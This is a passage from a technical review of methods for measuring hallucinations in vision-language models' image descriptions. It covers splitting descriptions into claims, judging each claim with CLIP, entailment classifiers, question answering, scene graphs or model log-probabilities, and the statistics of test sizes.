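| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.4% | 14.1% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 13.9% | 68.5% |

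Gemini 3 made hardly any hallucination errors in the decade study, but its close successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got more than one fact in six wrong here. Much of the gap is explained by the tasks, because the decade study's single sentence about the main event contains only a handful of claims, while the Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions touched on about 40 listed facts per picture, including colours, positions and lettering.

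The method may also inflate the rates. The judging model had no access to the pictures, so it would mark a correct description as wrong if the human caption was mistaken. Some of the listed facts are also subjective, such as whether the atmosphere is calm. On the other hand, the method does not count an invented object as an error if it has no counterpart on the list, which lowers the rates. The figures are more useful for comparing kinds of picture than for estimating visual entailment accuracy.

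Questions about absent objects can make models look better. *RRS-10K* (2026) tested models on rare satellite scenes. Several Qwen models rejected non-existent objects more than 98% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 89% of the time. On pictures with added noise, the best model scored only 80%.

### The prompt and the length of the description

Longer descriptions are more likely to contain a hallucination for a purely arithmetical reason. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is

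$$1-0.98^{5} \approx 10\% \text{ for 5 claims} \qquad 1-0.98^{50} \approx 64\% \text{ for 50 claims}$$

Visual entailment accuracy avoids this effect because it divides by the number of claims. But the claims can also become less accurate as a description grows. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites evidence that models then rely more on their own text and less on the image. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026), the older describer InstructBLIP hallucinated about ten times as much in long captions as in short ones. Asking for every small detail can lead the describer to keep writing after it has covered everything it can identify.

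A describer can also improve its score by writing less. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a correction method that reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 53% to 36%. Its captions were 18% shorter, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented did not fall. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), training with a single overall rating of each caption as the reward reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more facts.

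Whether the prompt permits the model to abstain also matters. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that many tests explicitly ask the model to identify unanswerable questions, so they don't measure whether it would abstain unprompted. The sensible choice is the prompt the finished product will use. The tester should publish that prompt with the score and the average number of claims per description.

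### Repeated runs

Describers usually pick each token partly at random, so the same picture and prompt can produce different claims on different runs. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, one configuration transcribed 167 of the 170 diagrams exactly, both with and without strong blur, but the three failures were on different diagrams each time. Averages vary less from run to run. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) compared typical and atypical medical images in five runs, and models did worse on the atypical ones every time.

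Describing each picture three to five times shows how much of a difference between two describers could be chance. It does not replace a larger set of pictures, because every run uses the same easy and difficult pictures. If people can't label all the descriptions, the tester should give them a random sample. A sample selected for rare errors, like part of SHEEP, is useful for testing a judge but does not give a fair estimate of the describer's error rate.

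### How many pictures are enough

When errors are rare, even a large test finds only a few. With *n* independent claims and an error rate *p*, the expected number of errors and its standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) are

$$\text{expected errors} = np \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

If a describer has a true error rate of 2%, 500 of its claims will contain about 10 errors, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Most tests of this size would find between 4 and 16 errors, which gives a measured rate between 0.8% and 3.2%. A confidence interval shows this spread. If a second describer has a true error rate of 3%, it would still make no more errors than the first in almost one out of five tests with 500 claims each. With about 2,000 claims from each describer, the expected difference in errors is twice its standard deviation.

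Claims from one picture are not independent, however, since one false claim can lead to another. A standard correction for this uses *m*, the number of claims per picture, and *ρ*, the correlation between errors in the same picture:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If *ρ*, the correlation between claims from the same picture, is 0.05, 500 claims from 10 pictures give about as much information as 145 independent claims, while 500 claims from 100 pictures give about as much as 417. Labeling a few random claims from each of many pictures is therefore better than labeling every claim from a few pictures.

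If the sample is too small, a describer that sometimes hallucinates can also get a perfect result by chance. If 1.5% of a describer's captions contained a hallucination, a test with 200 pictures would still find none about 5% of the time. The decade study used 200 pictures, so it can show that hallucinations have become rare in one-sentence descriptions, but it can't distinguish a describer that never hallucinates from one that hallucinates once in a hundred pictures.

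## Splitting a description into claims

One sentence of a description can contain half a dozen claims, some true and some false, so a splitter divides the description into a list of claims for a judge to check. The splitter is usually a language model that receives the text without the picture. The number of claims in the list is the denominator of visual entailment accuracy, so the splitting rules affect the score.

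### FaithScore

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAITHSCORE*, developed an early version of the method that later systems still resemble. It has three steps:

1. ChatGPT divides the text at its punctuation marks and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical. In "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan", the words before the comma are descriptive and the rest is analytical. Only the descriptive pieces go on to the next step.
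2. ChatGPT rewrites these pieces as claims of five types: entities, relations, colours, counts and other attributes.
3. A vision-language model receives the picture with each claim and answers whether the claim is right. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

One of the examples in the splitting prompt is "The image features a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it":

| Type | Claims |
|---|---|
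| Entity | There is a couch. There is a cat. |
| Relation | A cat is lying on a couch. |
| Colour | There is a red couch. |
| Count | None |
| Other attribute | There is a velvet couch. |

The labelling step matters most when a model answers questions that need reasoning. Analytical pieces made up nearly half of the researchers' annotated answers overall, but only a small part of the detailed descriptions. ChatGPT's labels matched the majority label of three annotators for 91% of 1,382 pieces. Even a correct label can hide a hallucination. If the white bird is a goose, "likely a swan" is still correctly labelled analytical, so the judge never checks it and the error isn't counted against the describer.

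Jing and colleagues also measured how closely the scores followed people's ratings of 180 answers. The correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR, the older count of invented objects. When they replaced ChatGPT's claims with ones people had corrected, the correlation rose to 0.58. With the weakest judge they tried, the same replacement made almost no difference (0.32 in both cases). Careful splitting therefore seems to help more when the judge is good.

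### The rules in current prompts

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, a method for filtering doubtful claims out of a model's answer, give their splitter four rules that are common in recent prompts:

- **One fact per claim.** "The mug is blue and chipped" becomes two claims.
- **No unresolved pronouns.** "It is chipped" becomes "The mug is chipped".
- **Nothing added.** The splitter may not infer that someone dropped the mug.
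- **Nothing lost.** Every distinct fact in the description appears in the list.

Not every prompt includes all four. The one in *A Glance Is All You Need* requires the splitter to break down every part of the caption, but its example leaves the word "He" in all three claims. This works if the picture shows one man, but if it shows two, the judge has to guess which one each claim is about.

Prompts also differ in how they handle interpretive remarks. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tell the splitter to drop remarks that the image alone can't verify, such as "a serene backdrop". *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains captioning models, keeps every assertion, including subjective ones and comments about the image itself. A later step accepts a claim only if it is true and a person could physically point to the thing in the image, so a remark about atmosphere counts against the describer. Keeping everything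 at first is more practical for a tester, who can then change the rule about interpretations without splitting the descriptions again.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues have the splitter restate a hedged claim as a direct assertion, so "It looks like morning" becomes "It is morning". This makes the claim stronger than what the describer wrote, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against adding anything. If the list marks such claims as hedged, the tester can still count them separately.

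The number of claims depends most on whether they may overlap. Roy and colleagues ask for both "dog" and "black dog", because the dog's presence and its colour are separate checks. They also ask for short phrases instead of full sentences. Vethiappan and colleagues ask for the fewest claims that cover the meaning, and forbid a general claim when a more specific one describes the same event. Their splitter must also keep a clause whole if splitting it would distort the meaning.

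### A worked example

The following description is invented:

> Two mugs, one blue and one red, stand on a wooden counter next to a box of ibuprofen 500 mg. The blue mug is to the left of the red one, and a spoon lies in front of them. It looks like morning.

It can be split into ten claims. The last column lists the claims that must be true for that row's claim to make sense.

| No. | Claim | Type | Depends on |
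|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are two mugs. | Count | – |
| 2 | The mugs stand on a wooden counter. | Relation, other attribute | 1 |
| 3 | A medicine box is next to the mugs. | Relation | 1 |
| 4 | The medicine box reads "ibuprofen". | Other attribute | 3 |
| 5 | The medicine box reads "500 mg". | Other attribute | 3 |
| 6 | One mug is blue. | Colour | 1 |
| 7 | One mug is red. | Colour | 1 |
| 8 | The blue mug is to the left of the red mug. | Relation | 6, 7 |
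| 9 | A spoon lies in front of the mugs. | Relation | 1 |
| 10 | It is morning (hedged). | Other attribute | – |

"Them" in the second sentence of the description probably means the mugs, but it could include the box. Claim 3 says "medicine box" rather than "box of ibuprofen" because a misread name would otherwise make both claim 3 and claim 4 false. The name and the dose are separate claims because a describer can easily get one right and the other wrong. Claims 4 and 5 are about the lettering, since the picture can't show what is inside the box.

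The list could also be finer. Claim 2 covers both the counter's material and the mugs' position, and claim 9 covers both the spoon's existence and its position. A splitter that followed the FaithScore pattern would add separate claims that there are mugs, a counter, a box and a spoon, and would split claim 2. It would probably drop the remark about morning as analytical. The description would then have 14 claims instead of 10.

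### How splitting goes wrong

A claim can lose necessary context when it is separated from the description. "The label reads 500 mg" is a poor version of claim 5 because another package in the picture might carry the same dose. The splitter has to resolve pronouns and also repeat whatever identifies the object, such as "the medicine box" or "the mug on the left". Giving the judge the other claims too can restore some context during checking.

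Splitting can also break the link between a property and the thing it describes. Roy and colleagues use the sentence "The woman wears blue and the man wears red". A poor split might list only a woman, a man, blue and red, and all four would pass even if the two had swapped clothes. The same can happen with actions. If "the dog is chasing the cat" is split into "dog", "cat" and "chasing", all three fit a picture in which the cat chases the dog.

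Other claims depend on something that may not exist. If the picture shows no spoon, it makes no sense to ask whether the spoon lies in front of the mugs. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, which deals with the reverse task of checking whether a generated picture matches its prompt. Models sometimes answered that a picture contained no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue. The researchers therefore arranged the questions in a graph, with an arrow from "Is there a motorcycle?" to "Is the motorcycle blue?", and skipped every question that depended on one answered "no". *FIHA* (2024), which tests vision-language models for hallucination, uses a similar graph but counts the dependent questions as wrong instead of skipping them.

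An example from Roy and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. The caption describes a black dog on a patterned sofa with several pillows next to it, and places a red ball by the dog's front paws. In the picture the dog is brown and there is no ball. Their list has twelve claims, and one of them, the front paws, is impossible to judge because the paws are mostly hidden. Of the other eleven, seven are true: the dog, the sofa, its pattern, the pillows, their number, and the dog's position on the sofa and beside the pillows. The four false ones are the black dog, the ball, the red ball and the red ball near the paws. Different rules for the list give different scores from the same verdicts:

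| Rule | Claims counted | True | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all eleven | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Leave out claims about the missing ball, except that it exists | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| Leave out the bare objects (dog, sofa, pillows, ball) | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The missing ball produces three unsupported claims under the first rule and only one under the second. Counting every dependent claim as unsupported follows most directly from the definition of visual entailment accuracy, because an image without a ball can't support a statement about the ball's colour. But one invented object described at length can then lower the score more than several separate mistakes. Reporting the number of invented objects next to the score makes this visible.

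Duplicate claims similarly distort the score because, as Cho and colleagues point out, they give one part of the text too much weight. ChatGPT, splitting descriptions for FaithScore, produced the claim "There are two suitcases" twice from "The two suitcases in the image are black". Duplicates are more likely in long descriptions, which often mention the main object again, and a splitter that works on one sentence at a time can't detect the repetition. The tester should therefore remove duplicates from the complete list.

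Trivial claims are a more general problem, because they are nearly always true. Suppose a description makes eight substantial claims and two are false, for a score of 75%. If the splitter adds eight true claims such as "There is a table" and "There is a wall", the score rises to 14 out of 16, or 88%, even though the describer has not improved. Testers can limit this by leaving out the claim that an object exists when a more specific claim already implies it. They should also use the same splitter and prompt for every describer, and publish the prompt. Even then, a describer that names many obvious objects will gain from a splitter that lists each one.

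### How good splitters are

Vethiappan and colleagues compared how three open language models split 100 sentences from SNLI-VE into claims. One of the researchers checked whether each list of claims was faithful, meaning it added nothing, and complete, meaning it covered every claim in the sentence.

| Splitter | Faithful | Complete | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 95 | 88 | 88 |
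| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 96 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 98 | 96 | 96 |

All three splitters rarely added anything, and the smaller ones' errors were mainly omissions. The best result, 96 of 100, is good but comes from an easy test. In the full test set, the best splitter found only one claim in 64% of the sentences and two in another 32%, so there was often nothing to split. With a sample of 100 sentences, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%. If each sentence in a ten-sentence description independently had a 96% chance of being split correctly, the whole description would be split correctly only 66% of the time. Descriptions with longer sentences would probably do worse.

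AGITA-Bench, a dataset that Roy and colleagues built to test judges, has longer texts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol split 600 captions and image prompts into 8,735 claims, about 15 per text, and annotators considered 93.35% of them reasonable as written. That leaves about one faulty claim per text. The annotators' instructions distinguish four faults, illustrated with a sentence about a woman in a red shirt who is holding a blue umbrella beside a brown dog:

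| Fault | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Needs split | Woman in a red shirt holding a blue umbrella beside a brown dog | It makes several claims at once. |
| Needs merge | Holding | It no longer says who is holding what. |
| Redundant | Shirt that is red | It repeats the claim "red shirt". |
| Not entailed | Smiling woman | The text never says that she is smiling. |

The woman in the picture is smiling, so the last claim would pass a visual check and raise the describer's score for something it never wrote. Annotators rated only the claims on the list, so the 93.35% does not measure omissions and is not directly comparable with the 96 of 100. Most texts also had only one annotator.

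Splitting a description into claims can leave out much of its content. Atabuzzaman and colleagues show a description of a pizza on a dining table, followed by six claims. The claims omit the meat on the pizza, the fork, the knife, the two bowls and the bottle, but include the "cozy and inviting atmosphere", which their prompt would exclude. The picture belongs to a test set from an earlier study, so the claims may not come from that prompt. If any of the omitted objects was a hallucination, a judge given only these claims could not have caught it.

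Prompt design measurably affects the results. On 30 image prompts, experts found that 96.5% of the questions from Cho and colleagues' method covered a single fact and 97.5% were unique, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% for an earlier method, TIFA. Cho and colleagues used separate prompts to list the facts, turn them into questions and find the dependencies. This left room for more examples in each prompt and worked better than a single prompt.

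*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for answers about videos. It compared claims from several models with claims that people had written for 635 sentences. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 81.8 out of 100, when it first replaced the pronouns and then split one sentence at a time. Splitting the whole answer at once scored 80.1, leaving the pronouns in place scored 79.8, and doing both jobs in one prompt scored 78.8. These differences are small, and because the score measures shared words, correct claims in different wording also lose points. Still, replacing pronouns first and then splitting sentence by sentence is a sensible default.

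A tester can check a splitter without looking at any pictures, by reading about 50 descriptions alongside their lists of claims and marking every claim that is missing, invented, repeated or too broad. Descriptions from the test itself work best, because a splitter that handles short captions well may still fail on long paragraphs.

### Claims or whole sentences

A tester could skip the splitting and ask the judge about whole sentences. Jing and colleagues define a sentence-level score for this:

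$$\text{sentence-level score} = 1 - \frac{\text{descriptive pieces with a hallucination}}{\text{all descriptive pieces}}$$

When each sentence is checked as a whole, one false claim makes the entire sentence count as false, so the result depends on how many claims the describer puts in each sentence. The first sentence of the mug description makes seven claims. If only the dose were wrong, a sentence-level check would also reject the correct claims about the mugs, the counter and the colours, and would not show which claim was false.

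The two scores can also rank describers differently. Jing and colleagues calculated both for six models from 2023:

| Describer | Claim-level score | Sentence-level score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.7% | 77.1% |
| LLaVA | 83.6% | 70.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 80.9% | 72.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 71.7% | 72.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 57.1% | 64.8% |
| Multimodal-GPT | 53.4% | 48.6% |

LLaVA falls from second place to fourth, and mPLUG-Owl rises from fourth to second. MiniGPT-4 scores higher by sentence than by claim, which can happen when false claims are concentrated in a few detailed sentences.

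Claim-level scores also tend to agree better with people, although the size of the advantage is uncertain. In Wan and colleagues' study, the claim-based score correlated at 0.86 with human scores, compared with 0.58 when a model rated each sentence directly. But part of the claim-based score measures how many sentences have a citation, which doesn't require splitting them into claims. On the two parts that do use claims, the correlations were 0.65 against 0.54 and 0.59 against 0.50.

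Roy and colleagues compared checking each claim in a caption with giving the whole caption a single rating. Across eight benchmarks, checking individual claims raised three models' average scores by 3.6 to 5.1 points. The gain varied by test. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 58.5 to 80.0 on a test that requires matching two captions with two pictures, but lost 2.5 points on a counting test.

Splitting captions into claims raised the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol on these benchmarks and AGITA-Bench from about $150 to $650. Sentence-level checking should cost an amount in between, because FaithScore's descriptive pieces contained about two claims each. Automatic checking is much faster than human labour. FaithScore took about 4 seconds per long answer, while an annotator needed 213 seconds to split and check one by hand.

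## Checking each claim against the picture

Once a description has been split into claims, a judge compares each claim with the picture. To check claim 8 from the mug example, "The blue mug is to the left of the red mug", a judge has to find both mugs, identify their colours and compare their positions. The methods below differ widely in how many of these steps they can do and in what they need besides the picture.

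### Image-text similarity

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for pictures and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector. Training on web pictures and their captions moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To check a claim, a program computes the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector *v* and the claim's vector *t*:

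$$\text{similarity}(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

This is the cheapest method. It needs no labels or reference captions, and one picture vector serves for every claim about that picture.

Its weakness is that a single vector holds little information about which property belongs to which object. If the two mugs swapped places, the similarity would probably barely change. The Winoground test measures this problem. Each item has two pictures and two nearly identical captions, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A method passes an item only if both correct pairs score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would pass one item in six, or 17%. Roy and colleagues found that CLIPScore, a metric that uses CLIP's similarity, passed 7.8%. It can do worse than chance if one of the two pictures scores higher with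 both captions.

CLIP also does poorly on claims from real descriptions. Atabuzzaman and colleagues scored claims from several describers and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%, and CLIP reached between 51% and 52% for four of the describers. On claims by Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, the average similarity was 0.204 for true claims and 0.201 for false ones. TripletCLIP, a version trained to recognise how objects and properties combine, still averaged only 52% when Saito and colleagues tested it. Similarity is therefore no use for checking single claims, though it may still help to find a picture that someone has paired with the wrong description.

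### Classifiers trained on entailment labels

A second approach is to train a model on pictures and sentences that people have labelled. OFA reached 91.2% accuracy on SNLI-VE this way. Once trained, the model needs only one pass per claim.

*What You See is What You Read?* describes a version with two labels, in which a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether the image entails the description. The researchers trained two vision-language models, BLIP2 and PaLI, to do this on about 110,000 pairs of pictures and texts. Many of the false texts came from a language model that made a small change to a true caption, such as replacing the knife with a spoon in a caption about a knife next to some carrots. A text-entailment model then picked the variant that contradicted the original most clearly. People who checked these automatic labels agreed with 94% of them for captions from the COCO photo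 collection, but only 77% for captions of generated pictures.

When the classifier fails, it is usually because it has learned patterns specific to its training set. SNLI-VE's sentences are short, while a describer's errors are often a wrong detail in a long, otherwise correct sentence. High accuracy on SNLI-VE's test set is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on a describer's claims.

### Questions and answers

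Before general models could check a claim directly, researchers turned claims into questions. VQ², the other method in *What You See is What You Read?*, works in five steps:

1. A grammar parser picks out phrases that could be answers, such as "some grass" in "two girls are sitting on some grass".
2. A language model writes a question for each phrase, here "what are the girls sitting on?"
3. Another model answers the question from the text alone. If its answer overlaps too little with the original phrase, the program drops the question.
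4. The program puts the question and answer into the template "is {answer} true for {question} in this image?"
5. A vision-language model receives the picture and gives the probability of "yes". The average over all questions is the score.

In one example, the picture shows a cat on a porch chair, but the text says that a dog is resting there. The answer "a dog" received a probability of 0.07. The question whose answer has the lowest probability shows where the text is probably wrong. The method raised the best result on Winoground from 16% to 30.5%.

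The researchers also built SeeTRUE to compare such methods. It has 31,855 labelled pairs of pictures and texts, both real and generated, from seven datasets. The SNLI-VE test set makes up more than half of the pairs.

VQ² runs several models in sequence, and each can introduce an error. Its questions also presuppose part of the text. "Who is resting on the chair on the porch?" has no good answer if the picture shows no porch. The method is now mainly of historical interest. Roy and colleagues ran it on eight benchmarks, which test whether a method picks the right caption or picture, agrees with people's ratings or counts correctly. It averaged 47.7, compared with 43.0 for CLIPScore and 74.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it simply rated the whole caption.

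### Comparison with a human reference

A program can check the claims against what people have recorded about the picture, instead of the picture itself. CHAIR, which counts invented objects, does this with very little computation. For example, *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) applied CHAIR to descriptions of 500 random COCO photographs, with each description limited to 140 tokens.

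A more detailed reference can cover more kinds of claim. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROVE, a benchmark of questions about 5,000 photographs. Each photograph has a human caption, 136 words long on average. A language model converted the captions into scene graphs, which record the entities in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them. Each graph contains about 41 such facts on average.

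GPT-4o then wrote 10 to 15 questions and answers for each picture, along with a short Python program for each question. For "What color are the planes on the concrete?", the program finds the entity "planes" in the graph and returns its colour. If the program crashed or returned a different answer from GPT-4o's, the researchers discarded the question. They removed about half of the remaining questions for other faults, such as ambiguity, which left 10,600. Three annotators checked each question in a sample of 170 and judged 98.2% of the answers correct.

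The programs check the benchmark's own questions, but they don't check the answers of the models under test. For that, a language model splits each answer into facts, and the score is

$$\text{truthfulness} = \frac{\text{facts in the answer that match the scene graph or the picture}}{\text{all facts in the answer}}$$

This measure has the same form as visual entailment accuracy. A fact matches the graph if its text is similar enough to one of the recorded facts. It matches the picture if Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text query, gives it a high enough score.

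The second check, against the picture, is necessary because no caption mentions everything. Suppose a model answers that there are "four labradoodle puppies" and the reference mentions four puppies but not their breed. A judge that sees only the reference may count the breed as an error. When Prabhu and colleagues removed the picture check, the score underestimated truthfulness by 15%, and its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.39. With the check, the score overestimated truthfulness by 11%. Three language models used as judges had lower correlations, between 0.20 and 0.32.

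The researchers also tried OFA in place of Grounding DINO, but the correlation was only 0.45. OFA was the weaker checker for these answers, despite its high accuracy on SNLI-VE.

Text similarity also gives too high a score to answers with small but important errors. GPT-4o read a photographed pocket watch as 10:10 instead of 8:30 and still got a truthfulness score of 75.3. It got 85.0 for reading the graffiti "BUSIER" as "BISTER". Such lenient scoring may help explain why the twelve tested models all scored between 82 and 88. For medicine labels or prices, a tester should compare the exact characters instead.

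### Asking a vision-language model

The most common method now is to give a general vision-language model the picture and the claim and ask whether the claim is true. This needs no training or reference caption, and the claim can be about anything visible. It requires one model call per claim, or one longer call for a whole list.

On Saito and colleagues' benchmark of sentences from real image descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro had an average AUROC of 79.8% and GPT-5 had 77.9%. The best open model, the larger version of Llama 4, reached 72.1%. These models are far better than CLIP but still rank a false sentence above a true one about 20% to 28% of the time. Their systematic errors include missing wrong counts and favouring their own descriptions.

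Averaging the scores of two judges often helps. On sentences by GPT-4o, the smaller Llama 4 and GPT-5-mini together reached 73.9%, compared with 69.7% for the better judge alone. The average was slightly worse than GPT-5-mini alone only on sentences by Llama 4, where Llama 4 was a much weaker judge.

### From yes or no to a number

A plain "yes" does not show whether the judge was nearly certain or almost undecided. Many models can also report the probability of each possible next token, which gives a finer score. Roy and colleagues subtract the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes" and pass the difference through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

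$$m = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}) \qquad q = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" a probability of 0.20. The remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens, such as the start of a longer answer. Then

$$m = \log 0.60 - \log 0.20 = -0.511 + 1.609 = 1.099 \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.099}} = 0.75$$

The score is 0.75 because "yes" has three quarters of the probability that the two answers share. Atabuzzaman and colleagues write the same quantity without logarithms:

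$$q = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})} = \frac{0.60}{0.60+0.20} = 0.75$$

The subtraction has to come before the sigmoid. Applying the sigmoid to each log-probability separately would give 0.375 and 0.167, and their difference of 0.208 has no clear meaning.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues had each describer judge its own claims in this way. For the four describers whose true and false claims CLIP could hardly separate, the yes/no score had an AUROC between 70% and 76%. But *q* is not the probability that a claim is true. Qwen3-VL-8B gave its true claims an average of 0.93 and its false claims an average of 0.77, so a cut-off at 0.5 would let many false claims through. The tester has to choose the cut-off using human-labelled claims.

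A score based on two answers also has no separate category for undecided claims. If the picture shows only the outside of a mug, the claim that it contains coffee might score 0.5, or higher if the judge relies on what mugs usually contain. Vethiappan and colleagues therefore compute a log-probability for each of the three labels and convert these into shares that add up to 1.

The label with the highest share of probability is not always the one the model writes, and the difference can matter. The labels to which InternVL3, an open model, gave the highest probability were right only 36.5% of the time with one detailed prompt, but 61.3% with a simpler one. A tester should check which version agrees better with human labels. If a commercial model doesn't provide token probabilities, the tester can ask it for a score from 0 to 100, as Saito and colleagues did.

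### Locating the evidence

A small object can get lost in a large picture, so some systems first look for the part that matters. VisExMEM, which Roy and colleagues presented in October 2026, checks a claim in four steps:

1. Grounding DINO draws boxes around the regions that the claim is about. A claim about a relation may need two boxes, and a count needs one for each object.
2. The judge receives the claim, the boxed regions and the full picture.
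3. The judge gives its yes/no score.
4. After all the verdicts are final, the model writes explanations from the recorded scores and boxes, so a persuasive explanation can't change a verdict.

The judge still gets the full picture because a cropped region can leave out something the claim depends on. A crop of the blue mug would not show whether the red one stands to its right. If the detector finds no spoon, the judge needs the full picture to check whether there is one.

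The researchers trained two versions of the judge, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples. Some examples changed a single detail of a true claim, such as turning a yellow fire hydrant green. The last stage of training rewarded the judge if covering the boxed region of the picture lowered the "yes" score more than covering a random region of similar size. This discourages verdicts that don't depend on the relevant part of the picture.

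The larger version averaged 72.2 on the eight benchmarks, close to the 74.0 that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged when rating whole captions. Training on changed details added about 9 points on the five benchmarks where the researchers measured its effect. Grounding DINO alone averaged only 35.6, less than CLIPScore, because finding a dog and a cat in a picture is easier than deciding which one is chasing the other.

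*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) directly tested whether models can point to an error. Each model was given a picture and a sentence that nearly always contained a mistake. It had to explain the mistake and draw a box around the place in the picture that shows it. The test set has 5,606 sentences and 2,569 pictures, mostly with real errors made by describers and image generators. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds a threshold.

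| Model | Correct boxes, threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Explanation score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.1% | 17.4% | 6.5% | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 22.8% | 16.4% | 62 |
| Base model before training | 15.1% | 12.1% | 9.1% | 54 |
| Same model after training on *GAVEL* | 42.6% | 30.2% | 18.4% | 58 |

GPT-5's explanations of what was wrong were often correct, but its boxes rarely marked exactly where. Its explanation score may be somewhat too high, since GPT-5 also did the grading. The boxes were usually about the right size, so most of the error was in their position. Training on about 35,000 labelled sentences improved the boxes much more than the explanations.

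Vethiappan and colleagues got much better boxes, but on an easier task. They took a short phrase from the judge's explanation, such as "person on bicycle", and used Grounding DINO to locate it. At a threshold of 0.5, the first box was correct 83.7% of the time. This figure excludes the 18% of cases in which the phrase matched no annotated object, and a whole person is easier to find than a wrong detail. A box can help a person check a verdict quickly, but it does not prove the verdict right.

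### Claims in isolation and in context

In October 2026, Vethiappan and colleagues, who work at Leiden University, published the most careful comparison of judging whole sentences and judging claims. Their system, Atomic Visual Entailment, uses two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, without further training. They tested it on the 17,901 pairs in the SNLI-VE test set and compared four ways of presenting a sentence:

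- **Whole sentence.** The judge receives the sentence as it stands and gives one label.
- **Claims together.** The judge receives all the claims from the sentence, with a note that they belong together, and gives one label for the whole.
- **Own splitting.** The judge splits the sentence itself and labels the claims and the whole in the same response.
- **Claims in isolation.** The judge receives each claim in a separate call. A fixed rule then combines the verdicts: contradicted if any claim is contradicted, supported if all are supported, and otherwise undecided.

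Judging the claims in isolation corrected 468 sentences that the whole-sentence method got wrong, but misjudged 644 that the whole-sentence method got right. The net loss of 176 sentences is only about 1% of the test set. However, 64% of the sentences contain a single claim, so splitting does not affect them. If the whole loss fell on the remaining 6,500 or so, it was nearly 3% of those.

The other results were as follows. For the first three rows, the table gives the best combination of model and prompt.

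| Method | Accuracy on the SNLI-VE test set |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 75.4% |
| Claims together | 75.7% |
| Own splitting | 76.5% |
| Majority vote of 12 answers | 76.9% |
| Learned selector | 80.3% |
| OFA, trained on the dataset | 91.2% |

Judging the claims together did about as well as judging the whole sentence, but the two methods often made different mistakes. They disagreed on 2,367 pairs, so the researchers collected 12 answers for each pair, from two models, three methods and two prompts. The hard part is knowing which answer to trust. At least one answer was correct for 94.1% of the pairs, but 12 random labels would include the correct one 99.2% of the time.

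A majority vote hardly helped. For the sentence "Two girls are handing out literature and balloons", the 12 answers split evenly among three labels, and the tie-break gave a wrong one. The learned selector gave the right label. It is a small classifier whose input is the 12 labels, their probabilities and the pattern of agreement between them, but not the picture or the sentence. The researchers trained it on answers to about 38,000 labelled pairs.

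Undecided sentences were the hardest for every method. The majority vote recognised 55.1% of them and the selector 68.2%, although the selector lost 5.2 points on contradicted sentences. The models often confused undecided sentences with supported and contradicted ones, but rarely confused those two with each other. Under the strict rule, confusing undecided with supported sentences changes visual entailment accuracy, but confusing undecided with contradicted sentences does not, since neither counts as supported.

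Part of the selector's gain may also come from learning how SNLI-VE uses its labels, including the faulty "neutral" ones. The same may be true of OFA. The selector also takes a lot of compute, with 12 calls per sentence, and it may stop working if the tester changes either model or a prompt.

The gains that Roy and colleagues found from claim-by-claim prompting seem to point the other way:

| Model | Whole caption | Claim by claim | Gain |
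|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.3 | 60.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.0 | 56.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0 | 77.6 | 3.6 |

The two studies' results are consistent given the prompts they used. Roy and colleagues' claim-by-claim prompt still contains the full caption. In a single response, the model splits the caption into claims, finds the evidence, scores each claim and then gives an overall score. This closely resembles the "own splitting" method, which was also the best single method in the Leiden study. In both studies, the gains came when the judge still had the context connecting the claims.

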